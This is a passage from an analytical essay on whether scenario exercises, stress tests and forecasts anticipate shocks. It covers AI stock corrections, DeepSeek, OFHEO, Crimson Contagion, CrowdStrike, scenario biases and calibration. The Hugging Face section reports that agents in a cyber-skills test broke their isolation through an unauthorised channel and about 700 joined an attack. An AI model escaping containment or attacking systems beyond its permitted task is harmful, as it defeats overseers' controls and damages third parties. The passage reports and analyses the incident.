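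The IMF had identified the scenario's main amplifiers a year earlier. Dagsavisen's *IMF advarer mot KI-krasj i verdensøkonomien*, a Norwegian report, says the IMF warned then that a fall in technology shares could do more damage than the crash of 2000–2001, because a few large companies dominated the share indices and lightly regulated private lenders were financing the industry's expansion. The Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the IMF estimated that a correction in AI shares could reduce world growth by 0.4 percentage points. October's figures are around three times as large. The two scenarios may start from shocks of different sizes, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the economy became three times as fragile.

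So the scenario mostly assembled known amplifiers and estimated their combined effect, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, cited by 凤凰网, estimates that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will average about 3.6% of GDP a year over the seven years to 2032. If a third of that spending disappeared, the direct loss would be up to 1.2% of GDP, and less if much of the equipment would have been imported. Any further loss would come from effects such as lower wealth and tighter credit. The IMF's economists could measure those effects by rerunning the model with each channel switched off in turn and comparing the results.

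### DeepSeek, January 2025

Real shocks are a harder test, because we can check what people had measured or imagined beforehand. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to the Government Office for Science, it had trained at a fraction of the cost of its Western competitors. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value. Shares in Constellation and Vistra, two American electricity companies that investors expected to profit from data centres, each fell by more than 20%.

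An analyst using trend data could have said that a cheap model was coming and that many investors were exposed to the same few companies. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an eightfold reduction in two years. Nvidia's large weight in the share indices was also public information.

She would have had much more trouble with the timing. DeepSeek had published a low training cost in late December for V3, the model its January release was built on, and the market took a month to react. Investors also had to decide whether cheaper training would reduce demand for chips or increase it by letting more people afford to use AI. Nvidia's shares regained almost 9% the next day, which suggests that investors had not settled the question. Jedlička's point about interpretation applies here, because the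 reaction depended on what people thought the news meant for everyone else's spending.

A workshop might have found the link to electricity companies. They did no business with DeepSeek, but their share prices depended on the same forecast of demand for data centres as Nvidia's. If organisers had asked fund managers which of their investments relied on that forecast, the managers could well have named power companies. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) describes a similar shock, in which stronger competition lowers expected profits and causes an abrupt correction even though AI delivers its productivity gains. It was published 15 months after DeepSeek's release, so it is better evidence that the IMF had learned from that shock than that scenarios can predict such shocks.

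### Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a test case for connectivity as an amplifier. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test of their cyber skills. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack. AFP reported that month that nearly 700 agents had coordinated it.

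Earlier trends had given good reason to expect such agents to be capable. METR's time horizons had been rising for years, but they measure how well an agent does on a task by itself. A curve fitted to them can't show what a thousand agents will do once they can communicate, so someone who watched only that curve would have missed the amplifier.

Scenario work had come closer. Seven months before the break-in, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) named unplanned communication among AI agents as a source of risk to whole systems. In one of its two scenarios, set in an electricity grid, agents that trade power copy each other and destabilize the market, or collude without explicit agreement. Agents in the grid also develop their own ways of communicating. In the other scenario, about social welfare, interactions between agents lead them to score people even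 though nobody designed a scoring system.

This anticipated the mechanism, though in a different setting and without a probability. It doesn't count as a success for stakeholder workshops, because Darius and colleagues are three researchers who also drew on risks others had already described. Their contribution was to apply known behaviour to new settings. For an AI company to benefit from their work, someone there would have had to ask whether its isolated agents were really isolated, and an engineer who ran the tests would have been best able to answer.

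It is also unclear how much the communication enlarged the attack. About 58% of the agents took part, which matches the share that the model of spreading failures gives for an R of 1.5. But the agents came from the same company and were in the same test, so some might have attacked without any contact. The order of events could help separate these explanations. Communication would be the more likely cause if agents usually joined soon after reading messages about the attack, and those that had read none rarely joined.

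### A fairer comparison

Neither case is strong evidence for one method over the other, because with enough papers on AI risk to search, we can usually find one that mentioned the right mechanism once we know what happened. In a fairer comparison, a team of analysts and a stakeholder workshop would each produce a ranked list of amplifiers for the same system before anything had gone wrong. Inspectors would then trace the contracts and network connections. Where it was safe, they could also switch the model off for an hour to see which links carried the damage.

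The scoring would have to penalise false alarms as well as omissions. Suppose the workshop named 50 links, of which five were real amplifiers, while the analysts named six, of which four were real. The workshop would have found one more amplifier, but it would have sent the inspectors to check 45 links that didn't matter, compared with two for the analysts. The extra checks could still be worthwhile if the additional amplifier was the shared data centre.

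## Do scenario exercises foresee shocks or improve judgement?

Scenario planners often claim that their exercises anticipate real shocks and that participants make better judgements afterwards. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other. A health ministry might correctly anticipate a pandemic but learn nothing from rehearsing it. An exercise based on the wrong pandemic could still help the ministry discover that nobody has the legal power to buy masks.

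We can assess whether scenario exercises foresee shocks by comparing an exercise with a later event that resembled it. An exercise may get the kind of shock right but get its size wrong or leave out factors that amplify it. Even if it gets all of these right, someone still has to act on the findings.

### A test that two failing companies passed

A stress test checks how a plan or institution would fare under a specified shock. Between 2002 and 2008, the US regulator OFHEO ran one every quarter on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which together held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. OFHEO calculated whether each company could survive ten years of stress in house prices and interest rates with capital to spare. In all 24 quarters, both reported far more capital than the test required. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually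 put in $187.5 billion.

OFHEO chose the right kind of shock but underestimated its size. Its scenario copied the path of house prices from a slump in and around Texas that began in 1984 and cut prices by 11% from peak to trough. National prices fell 18% after 2006. Prices in the scenario also rose for the first ten quarters, just when new loans become more likely to default.

A harsher scenario alone would not have fixed OFHEO's stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) ran OFHEO's model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*. The model still predicted that only about 0.5% of the companies' 30-year fixed-rate loans would default within two years. The true figure was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

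The model was wrong because lending had changed. OFHEO had fitted it to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan covered more than 90% of the home's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan covered less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Riskier loans had become an amplifier that trend data could reveal. Frame and colleagues found that refitting the model every quarter would have roughly halved its errors after 2006. The actual test never showed a shortage of capital, but with regular refitting and further data on borrowers and local unemployment, it would have shown one about a year before the companies failed. If it had also used the actual fall in house prices, it would have shown the shortage by the end of 2006.

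OFHEO had a practical reason to leave the model unchanged. The law required it to publish the whole test, down to the individual parameters, so any material change involved a cumbersome administrative process. The test also covered only loans that the companies already held, but the loans that contributed most to their failure dated from 2007 and 2008.

Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for choosing a scenario that turned out too mild, since making the companies safe against every conceivable slump might have cost more than it was worth. That is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the outdated model. The test may even have done harm by reassuring people. By the time it came into force, prominent economists had concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard.

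### A pandemic exercise in 2019

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise about an influenza pandemic. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and many other organisations. In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home, and the first American case appears in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

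The United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19 five months later. The virus was a coronavirus, but like the one in the exercise, it first appeared in China and spread with travellers. By 2023, the country had recorded more than 1.1 million deaths from COVID-19, nearly twice the number in the exercise.

The exercise was most accurate about amplifiers. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the United States could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines. HHS expected that imports would not fill the gap, because every other country would need the same goods at once. The department was supposed to lead the response but had no means of directing other departments and too little money to pay them. It estimated that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as the virus was identified. The first emergency funding in 2020, $8.3 billion,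 became law on 6 March, more than six weeks after the first confirmed case.

One obstacle was smaller than participants expected. They doubted that the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, could apply to a pandemic, so HHS concluded that money from the federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable. But President Trump declared an emergency under that law on 13 March 2020. Lawyers who identify a doubtful legal power in an exercise can't tell how broadly a government will interpret it in a real crisis.

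The exercise also started late, 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when HHS had already declared a public health emergency. According to Government Technology, officials in the scenario did not know how many people had the virus because there had been too little testing. Participants took the lack of testing as given and did not rehearse the earlier weeks, when they could have prevented it. In 2020, faulty federal test kits delayed testing during those same early weeks.

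HuffPost reports that The New York Times found the administration did little in response to many of the lessons, but it had little time to act. The head of the exercise signed his covering message on 9 December 2019, and the final report is dated January 2020, the month of the first American case. That was too little time to build a mask factory, for example. A fairer complaint is that HHS already knew about some of the weaknesses. It had designed the exercise because its responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies in which the usual disaster agency does not lead the response.

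The exercise may still have helped its participants. Dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department took part, and many later led the state's response to COVID-19. They would at least have known whom to call, though their involvement alone doesn't show that Connecticut did better as a result.

### Cloud Down and CrowdStrike

In January 2018 the London insurance market Lloyd's published *Cloud Down*, a scenario it had commissioned from the risk modeller AIR Worldwide. In the scenario, a leading cloud provider goes offline in the United States for three to six days. Lloyd's estimated the loss at $15 billion, with a 95% interval of $11–19 billion, and expected insurers to cover up to $3 billion of it (*Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy*, 2018). Insurance Journal (2018) gives a wider range of $5.3–19 billion for an outage at one of the top three providers.

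On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Lloyd's *Cloud Down* described a different event, but it warned that reliance on a few dominant cloud companies could create a risk for everyone who used them. A similar concentration in security software amplified the 2024 failure. *Cloud Down* also listed a simple mistake by an employee among the possible causes of its scenario, alongside terrorism and lightning.

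Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. In *Cloud Down*, the 1,000 largest companies bear 37% of the loss, or about $5.6 billion. The two figures are close largely by coincidence, because they cover different companies and different kinds of failure. Parametrix also has an interest in the subject, since it sells insurance against outages.

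The scenario would have been a poor guide to which industries CrowdStrike's update hit. The table compares each sector's share of the total loss, using Parametrix estimates from the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

| Sector | Share of loss in *Cloud Down* | Share of Fortune 500 loss in the CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 57% | Not given, but the lowest average loss per company |
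| Finance | 3% | 21% |
| Transport | 3% | 16% for airlines alone |
| Health care | At most 7% | 36% |

The 7% is what remains after subtracting the five sectors that Lloyd's lists, so health care's share can be no higher. The difference is partly because *Cloud Down* covers 12.4 million businesses of all sizes, but the way the systems failed also matters. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* found that industries that rely on physical computers took longer to recover. Technicians often had to repair machines one at a time, and hospitals and airports have many of them. This manual repair made the disruption worse, but there was no reason to include it in a cloud scenario.

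Lloyd's had come closer to the CrowdStrike outage the year before. One of its two cyber scenarios in 2017 was an attack on operating systems that many businesses run. The scenario assumed an attacker, but it would also have affected computers on customers' own premises. An insurer that had read both reports was better prepared than one that had read only the better-known report. Parametrix similarly advises insurers not to model future cloud failures on the CrowdStrike outage alone.

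Lloyd's hoped that its scenario would help insurers sell more cover. Gorelick (2024) reports that insurers would pay only a small part of the CrowdStrike losses, and Parametrix put their share at 10–20%, no higher than in *Cloud Down* six years earlier. Even so, CIO Dive cites an estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, potentially the worst single loss for cyber insurers in 20 years. Many companies choose policies with large deductibles, so the low share doesn't prove that they ignored the warning. Better evidence would be whether hospitals and airlines had started testing updates on a few machines before installing them on the rest.

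### The exercises nobody remembers

These cases are not a fair sample. People remember Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed, and they remember OFHEO's test because the companies failed. Suppose organisations run 200 exercises in a year, and each has a 2% chance of closely resembling some event in the following year. On average, four will do so, and there is a 98% chance of at least one, even if the organisers have no foresight. Journalists will write about the matches and ignore the rest. The DeepSeek and Hugging Face cases have the same problem.

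Counting every scenario in a set, including the ones that did not happen, helps to correct for this. Abdelwahed and colleagues did so for Polyscene, their scenario-generating program. They started it from the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, and in the resulting scenarios five of the 15 possible pairs of countries go to war. By January 2026 three pairs had gone to war, all of them among those five. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time.

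The result is promising, but the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had begun. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program's scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023. The researchers usefully report that the scenarios missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. A stronger test would be to publish the rules and the full set of scenarios now and count the hits and misses in 2031.

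### The UK's 2023 scenarios, three years on

The UK government's 2023 AI scenarios are a less selective test, because they attracted attention before anybody knew how they would turn out. GO-Science's replacement report, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), describes five futures for 2030, so any verdict in 2026 is provisional. An annex explains how each scenario changed but does not grade the old ones, so the middle column of this table compares them with developments the new report describes.

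| 2023 scenario | By mid-2026 | Change in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints: slow progress and disappointed investors | Contradicted so far, as capability, investment and use all grew quickly | Became Slow Burn, with a lower score for adoption |
| AI "Wild West": many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems | Partly matched, as China leads in open-weight models | Became Open Frontier, with capability cut from 3 to 1 |
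| Unpredictable Advanced AI: highly capable open-source models cause serious harm | Partly matched, but a few large companies still dominate the most advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce: technology companies' narrow systems start to replace workers | Partly matched, but the leading systems are general | Became Transformation Economy, with use raised from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: general systems spread fast and become impossible to evaluate fully | Partly matched, as use spread fast and METR ran short of hard tasks | Became Take-Off, with safety cut from 4 to 1 |

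Four partial matches out of five are less impressive than they may sound, because some were bound to occur. The scenarios' scores for capability and safety run from 1 to 5, so any outcome on those two axes would have been close to at least one scenario.

The outcomes that none of the scenarios included are more informative. Each of the five scenarios scored access to AI as either 1 or 5, meaning that either a few companies control the best models or almost anyone can run them. By 2026 a few companies led at the frontier while capable open-weight models were free to download. GO-Science had discussed both developments in its findings, but the scenarios treated them as alternatives. A department that tested a policy against the two extremes could have missed problems that arise only when both are true, such as a safety rule that binds the leading companies but has no effect on slightly weaker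 models that anyone can copy.

None of the 2023 scenarios scored global cooperation above 3, and by 2026 cooperation on AI was becoming more fragmented. The scenarios deserve only modest credit for this, because GO-Science had deliberately left out largely favourable futures so that every scenario would present policymakers with problems to solve. If governments had instead agreed on strong common rules, none of the scenarios would have covered that outcome.

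The revisions also show how quickly the bottom of the range moved. The Government Office for Science now considers AI unlikely to "conclusively disappoint", even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive. It cut the capability score for the successor to the Wild West scenario to show that progress slows in that future. A planner who had prepared mainly for AI Disappoints would have needed a new plan within three years. Trend data could have helped, because compute for the leading models was already growing several-fold a year in 2023.

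Some scores, however, changed at least partly for reasons other than events. The team lowered the safety score for Knife's Edge partly because it was merging two scenarios. It raised the adoption score for the workforce scenario because widespread job losses would require more firms to use AI, which corrected an inconsistency in the original version. GO-Science had warned that it prepared the 2023 set quickly, for an international summit that November, and might have missed evidence.

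Departments across government have used the scenarios, and demand for them continues, which shows that officials find them helpful. Judging whether the scenarios improved any decisions would require a record of decisions from before and after their use.

### When a good story seems more likely

A scenario exercise that foresees no shocks might still help people think. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed. The best-known experiments give reason to worry that stories make judgement worse.

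In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a study of 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since it includes the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, so they judged the more detailed scenario over three times as likely.

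How often people make this error, called the conjunction fallacy, depends on the wording of the question. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the combination. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, about 25% made the error. Workshop organisers can apply this by asking participants to imagine 100 comparable years and count the outages.

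In *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias, When It Occurs* (2021), Chandrashekar and colleagues recruited 1,032 participants to replicate an earlier experiment. They found the conjunction fallacy with a description of a fictional woman named Linda, but not with a similar description of a man named James.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which specialists considered several scenarios for the future of Canada and Japan. They then gave the scenarios probabilities that added up to well over 100%, although only one could happen. The effect was strongest among experts who drew on many different ideas, even though these experts had the better forecasting records in his wider study. They could more easily imagine how each scenario might come about, so they raised its probability.

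Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had found the same pattern with a simpler question in *Support Theory* (1994). One group of students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

Scaling the probabilities back to 100% doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a team starts with a 1% chance that the longest AI outage of the year will last ten days or more, and a 99% chance that it will be shorter. The team then writes three vivid stories about ten-day outages and gives each one 5%, which brings the total to 114%. Dividing everything by 1.14 restores the total to 100%, but the chance of a ten-day outage is now about 13%, up from 1%. Unless the team learned something relevant while writing the stories, it has no good reason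 for the increase.

Scenarios about harm may be especially prone to this. When researchers discussed GO-Science's scenarios with members of the public, participants found the risks easy to imagine and the main opportunities harder to grasp. This was partly because all the scenarios included serious problems.

### Where scenarios may help judgement

Some of the same effects can be useful when people are overconfident. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Paul Schoemaker, 1993) reports experiments in which students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios than they had before. Schoemaker argues that scenarios use one bias to counter another, because a plausible story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely to people who had been ignoring it.

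Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow. Suppose a manager's 90% ranges contain the true value only half of the time. If her errors follow a normal distribution, doubling the width of her ranges would raise that share to about 82%, much closer to the 90% she claims. But if her ranges already contained the true value 90% of the time, doubling them would raise the share to 99.9% and make them less useful to a planner. Researchers have to compare the ranges with outcomes to know whether widening them helped.

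*Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) tested a different bias, the framing effect, with about 250 graduate management students. This effect occurs when the wording of the options changes people's choices. For instance, a manager may reject a plan that "loses 400 of 1,000 jobs" and accept one that "saves 600". Students who had used scenario planning were less susceptible to framing, and those who went through the full process also made better decisions. This is good evidence for an effect in the classroom, but weaker evidence that scenario planning helps people foresee shocks, because a person who is immune to framing can still be consistently wrong about what will happen.

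Later studies limit the claim further. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied practitioners instead of students. Using scenarios did not reliably make them less confident. Their opinion of an investment rose or fell with its usefulness in the scenario they had considered, which is a warning against using only one scenario. After several scenarios, they tended to favour more flexible investments. This is closer to what planners hope for, since a flexible investment keeps some of its value if the future differs from what they expected.

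*When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental to Judgmental Demand Forecasts and Production Decisions* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) suggests that giving participants scenarios as well as past sales figures could worsen both their forecasts of product demand and the decisions based on them. Scenarios may do more harm when good data are available than when there are none, but the experiments on ranges, framing and demand differ in too many other ways to settle this.

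### Acting out a conflict

The strongest results come from role-play, which predicts how people respond to each other. Kesten Green's *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002) used six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a museum occupation by artists. Some participants read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list. Others played the people involved and negotiated, and Green treated the decision they reached as a forecast.

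The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Unaided judgement was right 28% of the time, and game theorists, who study strategic decisions mathematically, were right 37%. In the study, 933 people produced 158 role-play forecasts and 290 people produced 207 unaided ones.

A later experiment helps explain the difference. In *Role Thinking*, Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2011) asked people to think through what each side in nine conflicts would do, without acting it out. Organisational behaviour students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduate students 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time, so most of the benefit seems to come from the interaction. A single person cannot easily simulate how one side will react to the other's offer, and how that reaction will change the other's next move.

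The small number of conflicts limits this evidence more than the number of participants does. Groups that act out the same conflict share its peculiarities, so a hundred runs of the nurses' dispute reveal little about other disputes. If the accuracy of role-play varies between conflicts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an invented but plausible figure), the 95% interval for an average of 60% over nine conflicts runs from about 41% to 79%, which is still well above guessing at the low end. But much of this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong, who favour the method, and the same conflicts recur in their studies. Testing new conflicts with an independent team would therefore add more evidence than repeating the old ones.

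Green's participants also chose from a list of decisions, and he already knew that each conflict had occurred. His results therefore support using role-play to predict what regulators, insurers and developers would do after a model failed, but they don't show that role-players can predict the failure. This moderately supports RAND's crisis games, in which the organisers decide everything in advance except the participants' responses. However, the options are less clear in an AI crisis than in a pay dispute, and a game may omit the one that a real government would choose.

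### Testing for better preparation

Scenario planners can reply that most of these studies measure the wrong thing. Townend, Baden and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating futures*, argue that looking ahead can mean preparing for the future rather than predicting it. They concede that narratives don't guarantee success. The reply is reasonable, and researchers can test it. If exercises improve preparation, organisations that hold them should cope better with a shock than similar organisations that don't.

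Crimson Contagion allows a rough comparison, because 12 states took part and 38 did not. Researchers could check how soon each state ordered masks or set up a single channel for requesting supplies in early 2020. Comparing deaths could make the exercise look harmful even if it had saved lives, because the 12 included New York, Connecticut and Massachusetts, which the virus hit hard in the first wave. States that agreed to take part may also have been better organised already, which would make the exercise look more helpful than it was.

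Assigning organisations at random would avoid both problems. In the outage example, a regulator could have some insurers hold a scenario workshop and others spend the same time reviewing their existing plans. Six months later, it would switch off each insurer's model for a few hours without warning and measure how quickly staff got claims moving again. Some of the drills should involve a shock the workshop did not cover, such as a failed payment processor, because the planners claim that scenario exercises do more than prepare people for the situations they rehearsed.

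Such a trial would need about 93 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 30% of insurers recovered within the target time without a workshop and 50% did so with one. Few countries have that many large insurers, but a trial could include hospitals or local authorities, which also depend on shared software. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 21 studies of drills and other training for hospital staff and found only limited evidence that the training works.

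A useful third group would receive no workshop, only a written list of the weaknesses that the workshops had found. The list could be enough for a firm to fix some problems, for example by moving its backup to another building. But it would help little if the main benefit of the workshops is that engineers and claims managers get to know each other and practise making decisions together. If the firms with the list recovered as quickly as the workshop firms, the regulator could run a few workshops and send everyone else the results.

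## How can anyone be calibrated about a shock without precedent?

The £1 million backup would save an insurer £50 million in a ten-day outage, so it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such an outage is above 2%. No outage that long has ever happened. One forecaster puts the chance at 1% and another at 3%, so the decision depends on which of them the insurer believes.

### Why a single forecast can't be calibrated

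If a year passes without a ten-day outage, the insurer learns almost nothing about which forecaster is better, because both thought this was by far the most likely result. Even an outage would not prove the first forecaster wrong.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a paper on forecasting theory, measures it over all the times a forecaster stated the same probability. If someone gave each of 200 events a 3% chance and six happened, her 3% forecasts are well calibrated. For a single event the frequency can only be 0% or 100%, so no forecast in between could match it.

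The result also depends on which forecasts go into the set. If 100 of the 200 forecasts were about storms, 100 were about technology failures, and all six events were technology failures, she was well calibrated overall, but the probability she gave technology failures was half the rate at which they occurred.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without much skill by always stating the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that on questions about unlikely events, this can produce better calibration than trying to judge each case. But a forecaster who assigns every supplier the same 3% risk can't tell an insurer which supplier to avoid.

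### What the scores reward

Scoring rules reward forecasters for telling cases apart as well as for calibration. The Brier score of a forecast is

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better under both rules. Both rules are also "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

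The table shows how the two forecasters would score if the true chance of the outage were 3%.

| Score and forecast | If the outage happens | If it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0295 |
| Brier, 3% | 0.9409 | 0.0009 | 0.0291 |
| Logarithmic, 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 | 0.148 |
| Logarithmic, 3% | 3.51 | 0.030 | 0.135 |

Forecasting 1% for an event with a 3% chance worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, the square of the error, (0.03 − 0.01)². Forecasting 48% for an event with a 50% chance worsens it by the same amount. But the first error is a threefold underestimate that would lead the insurer to reject a worthwhile backup, while the second would rarely change anyone's plans.

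The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters better because it depends on ratios. An outage would favour the 3% forecast by three to one, while a year without one would favour the 1% forecast by only 1.02 to one. If 3% is right, each question adds an average of 0.0132 to the natural logarithm of the evidence for it. The logarithm of 20 to 1 odds is about 3.0, so the expected evidence reaches that strength after about 230 independent questions. Around seven of the 230 events would happen. The evidence would still fall short of 20 to 1 nearly half of the time by chance.

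Independent forecasting questions are hard to find when a system is concentrated. If 230 insurers rent the same model, one fault stops them all, so we learn little more about a forecaster's calibration by asking about each insurer than by asking a single question.

A good overall score can also hide poor judgement about rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others gets an average Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good at the others gets about 0.1, which looks better.

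*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) warns that ordinary scoring rules may give too little weight to the tail of a distribution, where the rare and extreme outcomes are. Statisticians can use weighted scores to emphasize the tail, but *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out that training a model on a weighted score does not guarantee reliable forecasts of extremes, and that a forecast can pass the standard calibration tests without being reliable about them. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. Weather forecasters can check thousands of days of rainfall, but nobody has a large sample of ten-day AI outages.

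### What four quiet years show

Suppose the sector has relied on the model for four years without a ten-day outage. If the yearly chance of one were 53%, four years without one would happen 5% of the time (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). So at 95% confidence, the record is consistent with any rate up to 53% a year. Twenty years without an outage would lower that limit to 14%, and reaching the insurer's threshold of 2% would take about 150 years.

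Some formulas turn a short record into a single estimate. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary year with an outage and one without, which gives 1/6, or 17%. A common variant adds half a year of each and gives 10%. The insurer should buy the backup under either estimate, but both estimates come mostly from the imaginary years. A better estimate has to use evidence from other events.

### Base rates and chains of steps

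An analyst could start with a wider class of events, such as long outages at any supplier of shared technology. Suppose she finds 40 payment processors, cloud companies and telephone networks with 15 years of records each. Over those 600 supplier-years, they had three outages of ten days or more, a rate of 0.5% per supplier per year. The 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, so the backup looks like a poor investment.

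But suppose that two of the three outages were at the five payment processors. If the AI model is more like a payment processor than a telephone network, the relevant rate is two in 75 supplier-years, or 2.7%, and the insurer should buy the backup. She can't tell from the records which comparison is right, but an engineer who knows why the processors took so long to recover might be able to.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a spectrum of such problems. Car insurers' estimates might differ by 20% depending on which past drivers they use, which is accurate enough for their business. Geopolitical events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, who pioneered forecasting tournaments, suggests that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or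 a forced currency conversion. Human extinction caused by AI is at the far end of the spectrum. People have proposed comparing it to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these comparisons provide no evidence about whether developers could build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The outage is a much easier case because computers have failed before and engineers have repaired them.

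Forecasters can also break the event into steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the model goes down for more than a day, a 30% chance that such an outage involves physical damage, and a 10% chance that the damage then takes ten days to repair. Multiplying these gives 0.6% a year. The first step happens often enough to check its estimate within a few years, and records from other data centres could help with the other two.

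Errors in the three figures multiply too, so if each should be twice as high, the answer is 4.8% instead of 0.6%. The calculation also covers only one way a long outage could happen. A court could order the developer to switch the model off, for example, and a 0.5% chance of that would nearly double the total. People tend to leave out causes that nobody has experienced, which makes the total too low, although vivid stories about each cause can push it too high.

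### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact far larger than any they have observed. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and that data from nuclear tests help establish what size of impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. They accept this estimate because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process.

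An analyst could treat outages in the same way. Suppose the model has had 40 outages of at least an hour in four years, or ten a year, and that the share lasting longer than x hours follows a power law,

P(D > x) = x^(−α).

The exponent α determines how quickly long outages become rarer. If the estimate of α is 1.25, about one outage in 950 lasts more than 240 hours (ten days), so the yearly chance of such an outage is about 1%. But with only 40 outages in the data, the 95% interval for α runs from 0.86 to 1.64, so the yearly chance could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 8%.

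This range also assumes that long outages have the same kinds of causes as short ones. A similar assumption is reasonable for asteroids, because small and large ones obey the same physics. But a one-hour outage is usually a software fault, while a ten-day outage might require a fire or a lawsuit, and data on 40 bad updates is little help in estimating the chance of a fire.

### Near misses and early warnings

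Near misses are more common than disasters, so forecasters can build a track record by predicting them. For example, they could predict how many outages will last more than a day next year, or how many backups will fail when firms try to switch to them.

Counting near misses doesn't lower the upper limit on a disaster's probability. Suppose there have been 50 near misses a year for four years, and none became a ten-day outage. At 95% confidence, the chance that a near miss becomes one could be as high as 1.5%. With 50 near misses a year, the chance of a ten-day outage in a given year could then be as high as 53%, the same limit we would get from the four years without one alone. Near misses help only when investigators learn how close each one came to disaster. For example, a fire that a technician stopped with the last working extinguisher is more informative about the risk than a hundred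 outages that ended on their own.

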